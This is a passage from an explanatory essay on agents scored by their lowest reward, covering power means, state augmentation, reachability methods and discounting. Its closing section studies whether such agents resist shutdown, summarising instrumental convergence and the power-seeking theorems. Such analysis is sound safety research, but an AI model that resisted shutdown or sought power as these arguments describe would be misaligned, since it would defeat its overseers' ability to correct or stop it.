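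This could affect how the robot relies on its equipment. Suppose each of its cameras has a 10% chance of being faulty, and an hour with a faulty camera scores 1 instead of 9. Using one camera for all four hours gives an expected minimum of 8.2. Using a different camera each hour gives about 6.2, because the day is more likely to include a faulty one. The expected total is 32.8 either way. A worst-moment robot would therefore use a single camera, even though about one day in ten would then be bad from start to finish. This is sensible when one bad hour ruins the whole day's work, as with the vaccine, but for ordinary housework most owners would probably rather have one bad hour than four.

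### How long the task lasts

A longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong, so the length of a task can change which policy a worst-moment agent prefers. Suppose policy A earns 10 at each step unless a mishap reduces that step's reward to 0. Mishaps occur independently, with probability 0.001 at each step. Policy B earns 4 at every step.

After n steps, the expected total is 9.99n for A and 4n for B, so an additive agent prefers A however long the task lasts. Discounting makes no difference, because A has the higher expected reward at every step. An additive agent would prefer B only if a mishap scored below −5,990, and it would then prefer B for tasks of every length.

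Under the worst-moment objective, A scores 10 if no mishap ever happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected minimum is

10 × 0.999ⁿ

This is about 9.0 after 100 steps, 6.1 after 500 and 3.7 after 1,000. It falls below 4 at 916 steps. If each step is an hour, the robot takes the risky policy, A, for jobs of up to about 38 days and the dull one, B, for longer jobs. If it were scored by its guaranteed minimum, it would choose B even for a single step. Scoring it by its lowest expected reward would make it choose A for a job of any length, because A's expected reward is 9.99 at every step, though a long run of A will almost certainly include a 0.

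The switch comes later when mishaps are milder. If a mishap scores 3, B becomes better only after about 1,945 steps.

The robot's past matters here too. On a 2,000-hour job, it starts with B. When 500 hours remain, a robot just starting work would choose A, since 6.1 is more than 4. But this robot has already had hours worth 4, so A can't raise its score and could lower it to 0. It therefore stays with B until the end.

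If a task never ends and every policy carries at least some fixed chance of a 0 at each step, a 0 will eventually occur with probability 1. Every policy then has an expected minimum of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer careful work to recklessness or to doing nothing. A long but finite task has nearly the same problem. With an unavoidable 0.001 chance of a 0 per step, two policies that would otherwise keep the reward at 10 and at 4 have expected minimums that differ by only about 0.0003 after 10,000 steps.

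Policies can still score differently if the unavoidable mishap is only moderately bad. If the mishap scores 3, the agent still has reason to avoid anything that scores lower. Policies can also score differently if the agent can keep reducing the danger. If the chance of a mishap starts at 0.001 and halves at every step, there is about a 99.8% chance that none ever happens. So on an endless task, the agent has a strong reason to make its surroundings safer, which may take resources.

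### Between the average and the minimum

Much of this behaviour comes from counting only one moment, and a designer can soften the rule with a *power mean*:

M_p = ( (r₁^p + r₂^p + … + rₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low rewards count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) proves that for any fixed set of positive numbers, the power mean never falls as p rises. The paper uses the power mean in language-model training to combine ratios for the separate tokens of an answer, but the same mathematics applies to hourly rewards.

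The robot's rushed day of (9, 9, 9, 1) shows the effect. Its slow day of (4, 4, 4, 4) has a power mean of 4 for every p.

| p | Power mean of the rushed day |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (average) | 7 |
| 0 (geometric mean, as a limit) | 5.2 |
| −½ | 4 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 3 |
| −2 | 2.0 |
| −10 | 1.1 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 1 |

The two days tie at p = −½, and at lower values the robot prefers the slow day. The exponent also determines how much good hours can make up for a bad one. When p is negative, a bad hour limits the day's score, however good the other hours are. A four-hour day that includes an hour scored 1 always scores below 4 at p = −1 and below 2 at p = −2.

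The ceiling rises with the number of hours, so one bad hour lowers a power mean less as the task gets longer. For example, a thousand hours with one score of 1 and 999 scores of 9 have a harmonic mean of about 8.9. A designer who wants one bad hour to matter as much in a month as in a day needs a lower exponent for the month.

Power means also have trouble with rewards that aren't positive. A single 0 makes the whole mean 0 whenever p is 0 or less, and negative rewards can leave it undefined. *RVPO* (2026) avoids this with a *soft minimum*, which for the robot's hours would be

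−(1/k) · ln( (e^(−k·r₁) + … + e^(−k·rₙ)) / n )

The soft minimum approaches the average when k is near 0 and the plain minimum when k is large. *RVPO* applies it to several standardised reward signals for the same answer, so that a strong signal cannot hide weak ones. At intermediate values of k, several weak signals all affect the result. Applied to hours, the soft minimum would distinguish the days (1, 9, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 1, 9), which tie under the plain minimum. With k at 1, their soft minimums are about 2.4 and 1.3.

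The same formula can also average over possible histories. García and Fernández describe a long-established criterion that replaces the expected total with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. For small k, this is roughly the expected total minus k/2 times the variance of the total, so the agent avoids unpredictable totals. A designer can therefore apply the formula both to the moments within a history and to the possible histories, and choose the strength of each separately.

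### Separating risk from unevenness over time

Economists wanted this kind of separation for models of saving and investment. In the standard additive model, one curve sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption, as the square roots did for the additive robot. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a class of preferences that allows the two attitudes to differ. In the notation of power means, the value of a state is

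V = ( (1 − γ)·r^p + γ·C^p )^(1/p), with C = ( E[V′^q] )^(1/q)

where V′ is the value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. C is the *certainty equivalent* of the future, the sure value that the agent finds exactly as good as the uncertain one. *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) points out that C is itself a power mean. The exponent p therefore sets the agent's attitude to variation over time, and q sets its attitude to risk. If they are equal, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a discounted sum.

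Taking each exponent to its extreme, with positive rewards and γ between 0 and 1, produces several objectives from earlier in this discussion.

| | Average over luck (q = 1) | Worst luck (q → minus infinity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted average over time (p = 1) | Additive objective | Heger's criterion |
| Worst moment (p → minus infinity) | Stepwise minimum | Guaranteed minimum |

The Epstein–Zin family does not include the expected minimum. An Epstein–Zin agent values a state by looking only at the present and the future, so it does not take the running minimum into account. Setting p to minus infinity and q to 1 gives the stepwise minimum, even though those values seem to describe a risk-neutral worst-moment agent.

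The stepwise minimum also depends on when the agent learns what will happen. Take the earlier case of a reward of 1 now and a lowest future reward of either 4 or 0, decided by a coin toss. If the toss comes after the first hour, the stepwise minimum is 1. If it comes before the first hour, the two possible days are worth 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The robot would therefore give up as much as half a point to delay the toss, even though the rewards and their probabilities are the same and it can't act on the news. The Epstein–Zin preferences that Stanca studies instead favour early news. The expected minimum is 0.5 regardless of when the coin is tossed.

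Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model of preferences over time describes an agent that sticks to its plans, doesn't care when it learns how a risk turns out, and has separate attitudes to time and risk. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) look for conditions under which all three properties can hold for a meaningful subset of choices.

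The expected minimum comes close to having all three properties. An agent that remembers its running minimum sticks to its plans and doesn't care whether it learns a gamble's outcome early or late. Its designer can make it more cautious by taking square roots of the rewards, without changing how it ranks days whose rewards are certain. But its attitude to the next gamble still depends on its earlier rewards, so its attitude to risk is not fully separate from what happens over time.

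## How hard is it to compute or learn the best policy?

When a task has no randomness, a computer can find the best policy for the worst-moment objective about as easily as for total reward. When there is randomness, it also has to track the running minimum, which makes the problem larger but still solvable by ordinary methods. The main difficulty is learning on tasks that never end, because the usual methods rely on discounting, which distorts a minimum in ways it doesn't distort a sum.

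### Working backwards without chance

Suppose every action has a known result, and write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Let V(s) be the best lowest reward the agent can secure from s onwards, counting r(s) itself. If the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible, its lowest reward is the lower of r(s) and V(f(s, a)). It chooses the action that makes this as large as possible:

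V(s) = maxₐ min{ r(s), V(f(s, a)) }

The reward r(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, and a cap never swaps the order of two numbers, so the agent can pick the best next state first and apply the cap afterwards:

V(s) = min{ r(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

In a final state, V(s) is r(s). The additive recursion is V(s) = r(s) + γ·maxₐ V(f(s, a)), and the worst-moment recursion differs only in taking a minimum instead of a sum and having no discount.

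For example, a robot in a five-room house starts in the hall, goes to the lounge or the corridor, and finishes in the kitchen or the study. The last two columns come from working back from the final rooms to the hall, with γ = 1.

| Room | Reward | Next rooms | Best lowest reward | Best sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| Study | 6 | none | 6 | 6 |
| Lounge | 9 | kitchen | min(9, 3) = 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
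| Corridor | 5 | kitchen, study | min(5, 6) = 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Hall | 7 | lounge, corridor | min(7, 5) = 5 | 7 + 12 = 19 |

The robot scored by total reward goes through the lounge to the kitchen, and the robot scored by its worst moment goes through the corridor to the study. Computing either policy takes roughly |S|·|A|·H operations for a task with |S| states, |A| actions and H steps.

The minimum also allows a shortcut that the sum doesn't, and the safe set is based on it. If we remove every room worth less than 5, a route from the hall to the study remains. If we also remove the rooms worth less than 6, we lose the corridor and no route is left, so the highest minimum reward any route can achieve is 5.

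### Which other objectives can a computer handle?

The recursion works because the minimum of a whole history depends on the future only through the minimum of the future. Wang and colleagues asked how far efficient planning extends beyond such cases. They assume no chance, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and look for one algorithm that can handle many objectives. Their algorithm requires three conditions:

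- *Symmetry*: the order of the rewards doesn't affect the score.
- *Approximate homogeneity*: raising each reward by at most a small percentage changes the score only slightly.
- *Insensitivity to small entries*: replacing very small rewards with 0 changes the score only slightly.

The minimum meets all three, as do the maximum, the median and the undiscounted average. The algorithm first rounds the rewards to a small number of levels. It then works backwards, recording for each state every collection of rounded rewards that the rest of the history could contain. Because order doesn't matter, it can store how many times each level occurs instead of storing every possible sequence. The running time is

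O( (|S|·|A| + T) · H^Θ(log(1/δ₁)/δ₂) )

where T is the time needed to evaluate the objective once, δ₁ is the level below which rewards count as 0, and δ₂ sets how coarsely the algorithm rounds. Θ hides a constant factor. This is polynomial in H for a fixed accuracy, but the exponent can be enormous. For the minimum, δ₁ and δ₂ are both proportional to the permitted error, and with each at 0.1 the ratio in the exponent is already about 23. Nobody would use the general algorithm for a minimum when the simple recursion is exact and takes |S|·|A|·H operations.

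Wang and colleagues also prove that dropping any one of the conditions can make the problem exponentially hard. In their example without symmetry, the agent chooses at each step between an action worth ½ and one worth 1, and both lead to the same next state. The objective gives a score of 1 if the agent exactly follows a secret list of actions, one per step, and ½ otherwise. Matching only part of the list doesn't improve the score, so an algorithm has to try combinations, and for 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ of them. A similar construction works when symmetry holds but one of the other conditions fails. It gives every action at every step a different reward, so the secret list can be identified from its rewards in any order.

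These lower bounds apply to algorithms that can evaluate an objective but have no other information about it. They don't imply that every objective outside the conditions is hard. For example, the discounted sum is not symmetric, because moving a reward later reduces its weight, yet it is the easiest objective in the field. The conditions therefore describe what a general-purpose algorithm can handle, and an objective with its own recursion may be tractable without meeting them.

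### Adding chance by storing one number

Wang and colleagues leave random environments open, and there the short recursion for the minimum fails. Averaging the future before capping it gives the stepwise minimum, which can be too high. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* has a remedy that turns the problem back into an ordinary sum:

1. Add the running minimum, h, to the description of the state.
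2. In the first hour, pay the agent its reward r in full and set h to r.
3. In each later hour, pay it min(0, r − h), then replace h with the lower of h and r.

These payments equal Bowling and colleagues' step-by-step rewards. After the first hour, each payment is the change in the running minimum, so the payments add up to the day's lowest reward. The construction adds a proof that the agent can compute the payments from a single stored number.

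Suppose the robot's first hour is worth 10 or 5 with equal probability. In the second hour, it can choose a guaranteed 5 or a gamble that yields 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4.

| Running minimum h | Expected payment, certain 5 | Expected payment, gamble | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −5 | −4.2 | gamble |
| 5 | 0 | −1.6 | certain 5 |

The best policy earns 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 after a good first hour and 5 after a bad one. Its average is 5.4, which is also its expected minimum. The choice changes when h is about 7.7.

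The paper proves that the expected total payment equals the expected minimum for every policy, not only the best one. Proofs about additive agents therefore also apply to agents scored by their minimum, including the proof that *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to the best policy. A programmer can put a small layer of software between the environment and an existing learning program without changing either.

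So the worst-moment objective is an additive objective on an enlarged state. This is consistent with the proof by two pasts, which ruled out only rewards that depend on the original state alone. It also means that a result covering additive agents with any state and any reward cannot rule out worst-moment behaviour.

The enlargement is modest. A robot with 1,000 possible states and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 has at most 11,000 enlarged states. An arbitrary objective might require the robot to remember the full list of past rewards, and after ten hours there are about 26 billion possible lists. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of control methods, describes enlarging the state in the same way to track the largest cost so far, and notes that policies that use the larger state require more computation. In the risk-averse version it covers, the best policy also depends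 on the system's starting state and how risk-averse the designer has made the system.

These payments cause two practical problems. First, most learning programs discount by default. If γ is 0.99 and the running minimum falls from 9 to 1 in the hundredth hour, the discounted payment is about −3 instead of −8. The agent would then be optimising something between a minimum and an ordinary discounted sum, and late disasters would count for less, which the worst-moment objective was supposed to prevent. Second, the payments are often all 0. An agent early in training that does badly in its first hour gets no further payments unless it does even worse, so it learns little from the rest of that run, whereas the ordinary rewards would have given it feedback every hour.

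Control engineers often avoid storing the running minimum by planning for the worst luck. If an opponent picks the outcome of every chance event, the recursion becomes

V(s) = min{ r(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) }

where d is the opponent's choice and s′ is the state that results. This is exact without any memory, because a cap passes through another minimum as harmlessly as it passes through a maximum. Only averaging causes the trouble. The price is that the robot now maximises its guaranteed minimum, with all the pessimism that this involves.

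### One threshold is easy, but several can conflict

Another way to see why the past matters is to break the expected minimum into yes-or-no questions. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the expected minimum is

P(lowest ≥ 1) + P(lowest ≥ 2) + … + P(lowest ≥ 10)

where P(lowest ≥ c) is the probability that every reward in the history is at least c. For example, a day whose lowest reward is 4 passes the first four tests and fails the rest, so it scores 4.

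Each test alone needs no memory of past rewards. Let P_c(s) be the best achievable probability of never falling below c from state s onwards. It is 0 if r(s) is below c, and otherwise it is the largest expected value of P_c(s′) over the available actions, where s′ is the next state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the equivalent recursion for the probability of breaking a safety rule. The recursion still holds when transitions are random because every score is 0 or 1. Capping such a score at 1 changes nothing, and capping it at 0 always gives 0, so capping before averaging gives the same result as capping after.

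The difficulty is that the best policy for one test may be bad for another. The robot's choice between a certain 5 and the gamble on 9 or 1 is an example, assuming the robot has no earlier rewards to take into account.

| Threshold | Chance of passing, certain 5 | Chance of passing, gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 each | 0.6 each |
| 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 0 each | 0.6 each |
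| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5.8 |

Taking the better option at every threshold would give 7.4, but the robot can take only one option, so the most it can get is 5.8. A designer who solved ten separate safety problems and added up the answers would greatly overestimate what a single agent could do.

The robot can work out from the running minimum which tests it has already failed. At a running minimum of 5, it has failed every test above 5, so only the first five still count. The robot now prefers the certain 5 because it passes all five tests, for a total of 5, while the gamble's total is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4.

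The conflict disappears when nothing is random, because one policy is then best for all the thresholds at once. If the highest minimum reward a policy can guarantee from a state is 5, then a policy that achieves it passes every test up to 5, and no policy passes any test above 5.

### Why learning needs a contraction

A learning agent usually doesn't know the environment in advance and can't start at the end and work back. It begins with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the recursion. Whether this works depends largely on whether the update is a *contraction*. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, define this with a number κ that is at least 0 and less than 1. For any two sets of guesses A and B, an update M must satisfy

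‖M(A) − M(B)‖ ≤ κ·‖A − B‖

where ‖A − B‖ is the largest difference between the two guesses at any state. So every update shrinks the largest disagreement by at least a fixed proportion. It follows that only one set of values solves the recursion, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.

The discounted sum is a contraction with κ = γ. If two guesses of the next state's value differ by 10 and γ is 0.9, the new guesses differ by at most 9. The plain minimum isn't a contraction, because when two guesses A and B are both below the present reward r, min{r, A} and min{r, B} equal A and B, so the difference doesn't shrink.

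This can leave the agent with a wrong answer that it never corrects. If the robot can sit on its charging dock for ever, with a reward of 6 every hour, the true value is 6 and the recursion there is V = min{6, V}. But 3 and −100 also solve this equation. A robot that starts with a guess of 0 will keep updating it to min{6, 0} = 0. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant below every reward is a false solution of this kind, so the calculation has to start from the rewards. That is easy enough when the values are stored in a table, but a neural network normally starts with more or less random values.

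An undiscounted sum also fails on the dock, since V = 6 + V has no solution. Endless tasks therefore cause trouble for both objectives until the designer adds a discount. If the task has a fixed end and the state includes the time left, neither objective has this problem, because the final reward determines the last value and the earlier values follow from it.

A contraction can also save time, because a good starting guess shortens the computation. A designer can solve the problem on a coarse grid and use the result as the starting guess on a finer one, or start from the solution to a similar problem. A contraction also allows *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a fixed policy and improving it. Akametalu and colleagues tested their discounted minimum, described below, on a simple moving object with 500 possible actions. Policy iteration took about 10 seconds, compared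 with 65 for ordinary updating, but it also spent more than five minutes on its transition matrices, which made it much slower overall.

### Discounting a minimum

The obvious way to get a contraction is to discount the rewards inside the minimum, as in min{r₁, γ·r₂, γ²·r₃, …}. Tang and colleagues treat this as one case of a general recursion. An *update function* combines the present reward with a summary of later rewards, and a final step turns the summary into a score. The summary is the total of later rewards when the score is a sum, and the lowest of them when the score is a minimum. When the score is the range of the rewards, the summary must include both the highest and the lowest, and the final step subtracts one from the other. They prove that if the update function is a contraction, the recursion for a given policy has only one solution.

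The discounted minimum meets this condition, but on an endless task with positive rewards its only solution is useless. Suppose every reward is between 1 and 10 and γ is 0.9. After 44 steps, even a reward of 10 is discounted to less than 0.1. The discounted rewards approach 0 under every policy, so every policy has a value of 0. A learning agent would reliably converge to that value and have no reason to prefer one action to another. The plain minimum avoids this problem, but Tang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't cover it because its update isn't a contraction.

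Akametalu and colleagues noticed the same problem and solved it by shifting the scale. Let L be a number at least as large as every reward. They subtract L from each reward, discount the result, take the minimum and add L back:

L + min{ r₁ − L, γ·(r₂ − L), γ²·(r₃ − L), … }

All the terms inside the minimum are now 0 or negative, so discounting brings them closer to 0 and makes late moments less likely to set the score. If L is 10 and every reward is 6, the formula correctly gives 6. But with γ at 0.9, a reward of 0 that comes nine or more steps later doesn't affect the score, because discounting shrinks its shortfall of 10 below the present shortfall of 4. The robot would respond to the coming disaster only when it was closer, and by then it might be too late to avoid. Raising γ to 0.99 lets a reward of 0 affect the score from up to 91 steps away.

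Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, discount in a different way. In terms of rewards, the recursion is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·r(s) + γ·min{ r(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

which is a weighted average of the present reward and the ordinary recursion. It is a contraction, and on the dock its only solution is the correct value of 6. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the task continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it stops, and the present reward is the only one that counts. Otherwise, the agent gets the lower of the present reward and the value of the future.

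Under this interpretation, V is again the stepwise minimum, with the stopping time as the source of chance. It isn't quite the expected minimum of a task that stops at random, because the formula compares the present reward with the value of the next state, which is already an average over the possible stopping times. For example, suppose a path has rewards of 4 and 8, followed by 0 forever, and L is 10.

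| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lowest reward | 0 | 0 |
| Expected minimum if the task stops at random | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Fisac and colleagues' value | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Akametalu and colleagues' value | 1.9 | 0.20 |

Both discounted values are too high, and they approach the true value as γ approaches 1. They can never be too low, because Akametalu and colleagues' discount only shrinks shortfalls, and Fisac and colleagues' formula replaces part of the minimum with a present reward that is at least as large. For safety, overestimating is the worse error. If a reward of 0 counts as a failure, both methods give the start of this path a positive value at any γ below 1, and so classify it as safe.

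Akametalu and colleagues propose raising the threshold. A designer who knows how soon the worst moment must come can raise it enough to catch every unsafe state. Here the worst moment comes within two steps, so with γ at 0.9 the threshold rises from 0 to 10 × (1 − 0.81) = 1.9, which is just enough to catch this unsafe state. But the higher threshold also excludes some safe states, and on an endless task the designer may not know any such time limit. Hsu and colleagues give a discounted method for tasks where the agent must reach a target without failing on the way. They prove that it never counts a state as good if the agent cannot do this from there, and say that the earlier safety-only method lacks this guarantee.

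None of these formulas allows for chance. In a random environment, the undiscounted recursion does not in general give the expected worst cost along a path, although Ganai and colleagues write that it does. In the earlier example, the reward is 1 now and a coin toss makes the lowest later reward 4 or 0. If the toss determines the very next state, an agent that learns from sampled moves averages min(1, 4) and min(1, 0) to get the correct answer, 0.5. If the toss comes one step later, the next state already has an averaged value of 2, and the agent gets min(1, 2) = 1.

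Tang and colleagues' version for random environments can keep the whole probability distribution of the lowest future reward instead of its average. This is enough to evaluate a fixed policy correctly, but not to choose a policy. Whether a certain 5 is better than a gamble on 9 or 1 depends on the lowest reward so far, which no description of the future includes. They leave a full investigation of these difficulties to future work.

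### Continuous time and the number of dimensions

A car's position and speed change continuously, so control engineers usually replace the step-by-step recursion with a differential equation. Let f(s, a) now mean the rate at which the state changes under action a, and let V(s, t) be the best lowest reward between time t and the end of the task. Without an opponent, the equation in Akametalu and colleagues' paper is

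0 = min{ r(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V·f(s, a) }

where ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time, and ∇V is its slope in each direction of the state. At least one of the two terms must be 0. If the first is 0, the present moment is the worst on the best available path. If the second is 0, the worst moment may lie ahead, and V stays constant as the agent moves towards it. The equation for an undiscounted sum is

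0 = r(s) + ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V·f(s, a)

so in that case V falls steadily as the agent collects its rewards.

Value functions of this kind often have creases, where the slope doesn't exist. A crease can occur, for example, where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution, called the *viscosity solution*, that allows for creases. The standard *User's guide to viscosity solutions of second order partial differential equations* lists a 1989 paper by Barron and Ishii, *The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost*, on the same problem with the signs reversed. For systems with random noise, *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control Problems with Running Maximum Cost* (Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani, 2018) characterises the value function by a more complicated equation and proves that a numerical method converges to the solution.

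The usual numerical methods divide the state space into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Akametalu and colleagues used 161 points in each direction for an object with a position and a speed, which makes about 26,000 points. The same resolution in six dimensions would need about 17 trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used grid methods on systems with at most six dimensions, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about five. Grid methods have the same problem with an additive objective. When outcomes are random, the worst-moment objective adds one more dimension, because the grid must also include the running minimum.

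Learning can handle systems with more dimensions because a neural network doesn't need a value for every grid point. Fisac and colleagues checked their method against exact solutions on small problems, then applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. Ganai and colleagues' survey includes later work with 112 dimensions. But a network's values are only approximate, so the proof that the exact recursion has one correct solution doesn't show that the network has found it. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues don't assume that the learned policy is safe. A supervisor uses a model of the system to check the policy's plans in advance, and the safety guarantee comes from the supervisor.

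### Recovering the safe set from a sum

The discounted minimums above lose the exact safe set, but an ordinary discounted sum can recover it. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) prove that if the cost is 0 outside a chosen region and negative inside it, the lowest achievable total is negative exactly for the states from which the agent can reach the region. They note that the same argument works for avoiding a region if the agent maximises the total instead of minimising it.

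For the household robot, we could choose a threshold c and replace each reward with

ρ(s) = min(0, r(s) − c)

ρ is 0 when the reward is at least c, and otherwise equals the reward minus c. Because ρ is never positive, no later reward can cancel a shortfall. The best discounted sum of ρ is therefore 0 if some policy keeps every reward at or above c, and negative if none does. Discounting shrinks a distant shortfall but can't turn a negative number into 0, so the sum identifies the safe set exactly for any γ between 0 and 1. The recursion is a contraction, as it is for any discounted sum.

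The formula is the payment min(0, r − h) from the running-minimum construction, with a fixed threshold in place of the running minimum. The robot needs no memory because a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the past.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result while keeping the minimum. Applied to the robot, its method subtracts the threshold c from each reward before discounting, then takes the lowest of r₁ − c, γ·(r₂ − c) and so on. For a policy that always stays above the threshold, this tends to 0 on an endless task, as the simple discounted minimum did. But the 0 now distinguishes that policy from one that ever falls below the threshold, which gets a negative number.

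Values are harder to keep exact once an agent has to learn them. With γ at 0.9, a shortfall of 3 that comes 100 steps later changes the discounted sum by less than 0.0001. A neural network's error could easily be larger than that, and the agent then couldn't tell a distant danger from no danger.

A sum of shortfalls also doesn't produce worst-moment behaviour outside the safe set. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the robot can't avoid falling below it. It can have either one hour worth 1 or four hours in a row worth 3 each, with good hours afterwards in both cases. The first option has a shortfall of 3, and the second has a discounted total of about 3.4 when γ is 0.9. A robot that minimizes the sum therefore takes the hour worth 1, while a worst-moment robot takes the four hours worth 3. Inside the safe set, every policy that never falls below the threshold has a sum of 0, so the robot has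 no reason to prefer a day of 9s to a day of 4s.

If the environment has no randomness, a designer can find the full worst-moment value by repeating the calculation at every threshold. V(s) is the highest threshold c for which the best sum is 0, so with whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, solving ten ordinary discounted-sum problems is enough. If there is randomness, the same ten problems instead give the minimum reward the robot can guarantee, because even a tiny probability of a reward below c makes the expected sum negative. The robot then becomes as pessimistic as one that plans for the worst luck.

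## Does a worst-moment agent resist shutdown and keep its options open?

Whether a worst-moment agent resists shutdown depends mainly on how its designer scores shutdown. If scoring stops when somebody switches the agent off, the agent never has a reason to resist and may even switch itself off. If shutdown has its own reward, the agent resists when that reward would be a new low that it could avoid by staying on. Most published arguments about shutdown concern agents scored by total reward, and only some of those arguments apply to worst-moment agents.

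### Why a capable agent might resist

The usual argument is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is the clearest example, because a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after somebody switches it off. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's reasoning, developing technology and acquiring resources.

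Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* separates two claims in the thesis, that these things would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail.

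In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turn part of the thesis into theorems about additive agents. They ask what the best policy does under "most" reward functions. They count these by taking any list of rewards and considering every way of shuffling it among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is worth the most in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a player who picks the best outcome stays alive in four of the six.

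Turner and colleagues have two main results of this kind, one of which holds for any discount factor. If the paths that follow one action include a relabelled copy of all the paths that follow another, the first action is optimal for at least as many shufflings as the second. The copy has to match the original moment by moment, which rarely happens in real environments.

The other result covers many more environments, but only for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. States the agent only passes through don't affect that average. If it could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any one of them, most shufflings lead it to settle in a different one. Designers often model shutdown as a single permanent state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

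Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent needn't be optimal, as long as its choices are *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings, such as by swapping the utilities of two outcomes, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to death can be matched with n different settings that lead to survival, without using any of them twice, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. This applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including satisficing. A satisficer that picks at random among the Pac-Man outcomes worth at least 5 has an even chance of dying in four of the six orders and always survives in the other two.

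### Which theorems carry over to the lowest reward

The result about copied paths also holds for the minimum, as long as nothing is random. Suppose that shutting down gives a better lowest reward than continuing, and that some path through the continuing side is a relabelled copy of the shutdown path. Swapping the two paths' rewards gives the copied path shutdown's old score and gives shutdown the copied path's old score, which was lower. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there is a different one that favours continuing. The argument only requires that swapping two paths' rewards also swaps their scores, which is true for both minimums and sums.

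When outcomes depend on chance, the worst-moment version needs a stricter kind of copy, one that preserves the probabilities of whole histories. Turner and colleagues compare policies by how often they are expected to visit each state, which is enough to calculate expected total reward. But two policies can have the same expected visits and different expected minimums, as with the single coin toss and the separate tosses that Stanca compared.

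The result about long-run averages doesn't carry over to a worst-moment agent, because its score also depends on the states it passes through. One bad hour on the way to a good state lowers its score as much as ending up in an equally bad state would.

Turner and Tadepalli's result covers a worst-moment agent if each outcome is a whole history and its utility is the lowest reward in that history. But they then count ways of shuffling utilities among histories, which isn't the same as shuffling rewards among states. For example, if three histories pass through the same corridor, one low reward there lowers all three utilities together.

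### A corridor and three rooms

In a small example, an agent starts in a state where it can either shut down or continue through a corridor to a choice of three rooms. Shutdown is permanent, and so is the choice of room. Each of the six states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all six rewards before it chooses.

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward compares the shutdown reward with the highest reward among the three rooms. Each of the four permanent states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent continues with probability 3/4.

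Let s, d and c be the rewards at the start, in shutdown and in the corridor, and let m be the reward in the best room. The worst-moment agent scores shutting down as min(s, d) and continuing as min(s, c, m). The lowest of these four rewards determines its choice.

| Lowest of the four | Probability | What the agent prefers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown, d | 19/60 | continuing |
| Corridor, c | 19/60 | shutting down |
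| Best room, m | 3/60 | shutting down |
| Start, s | 19/60 | neither |

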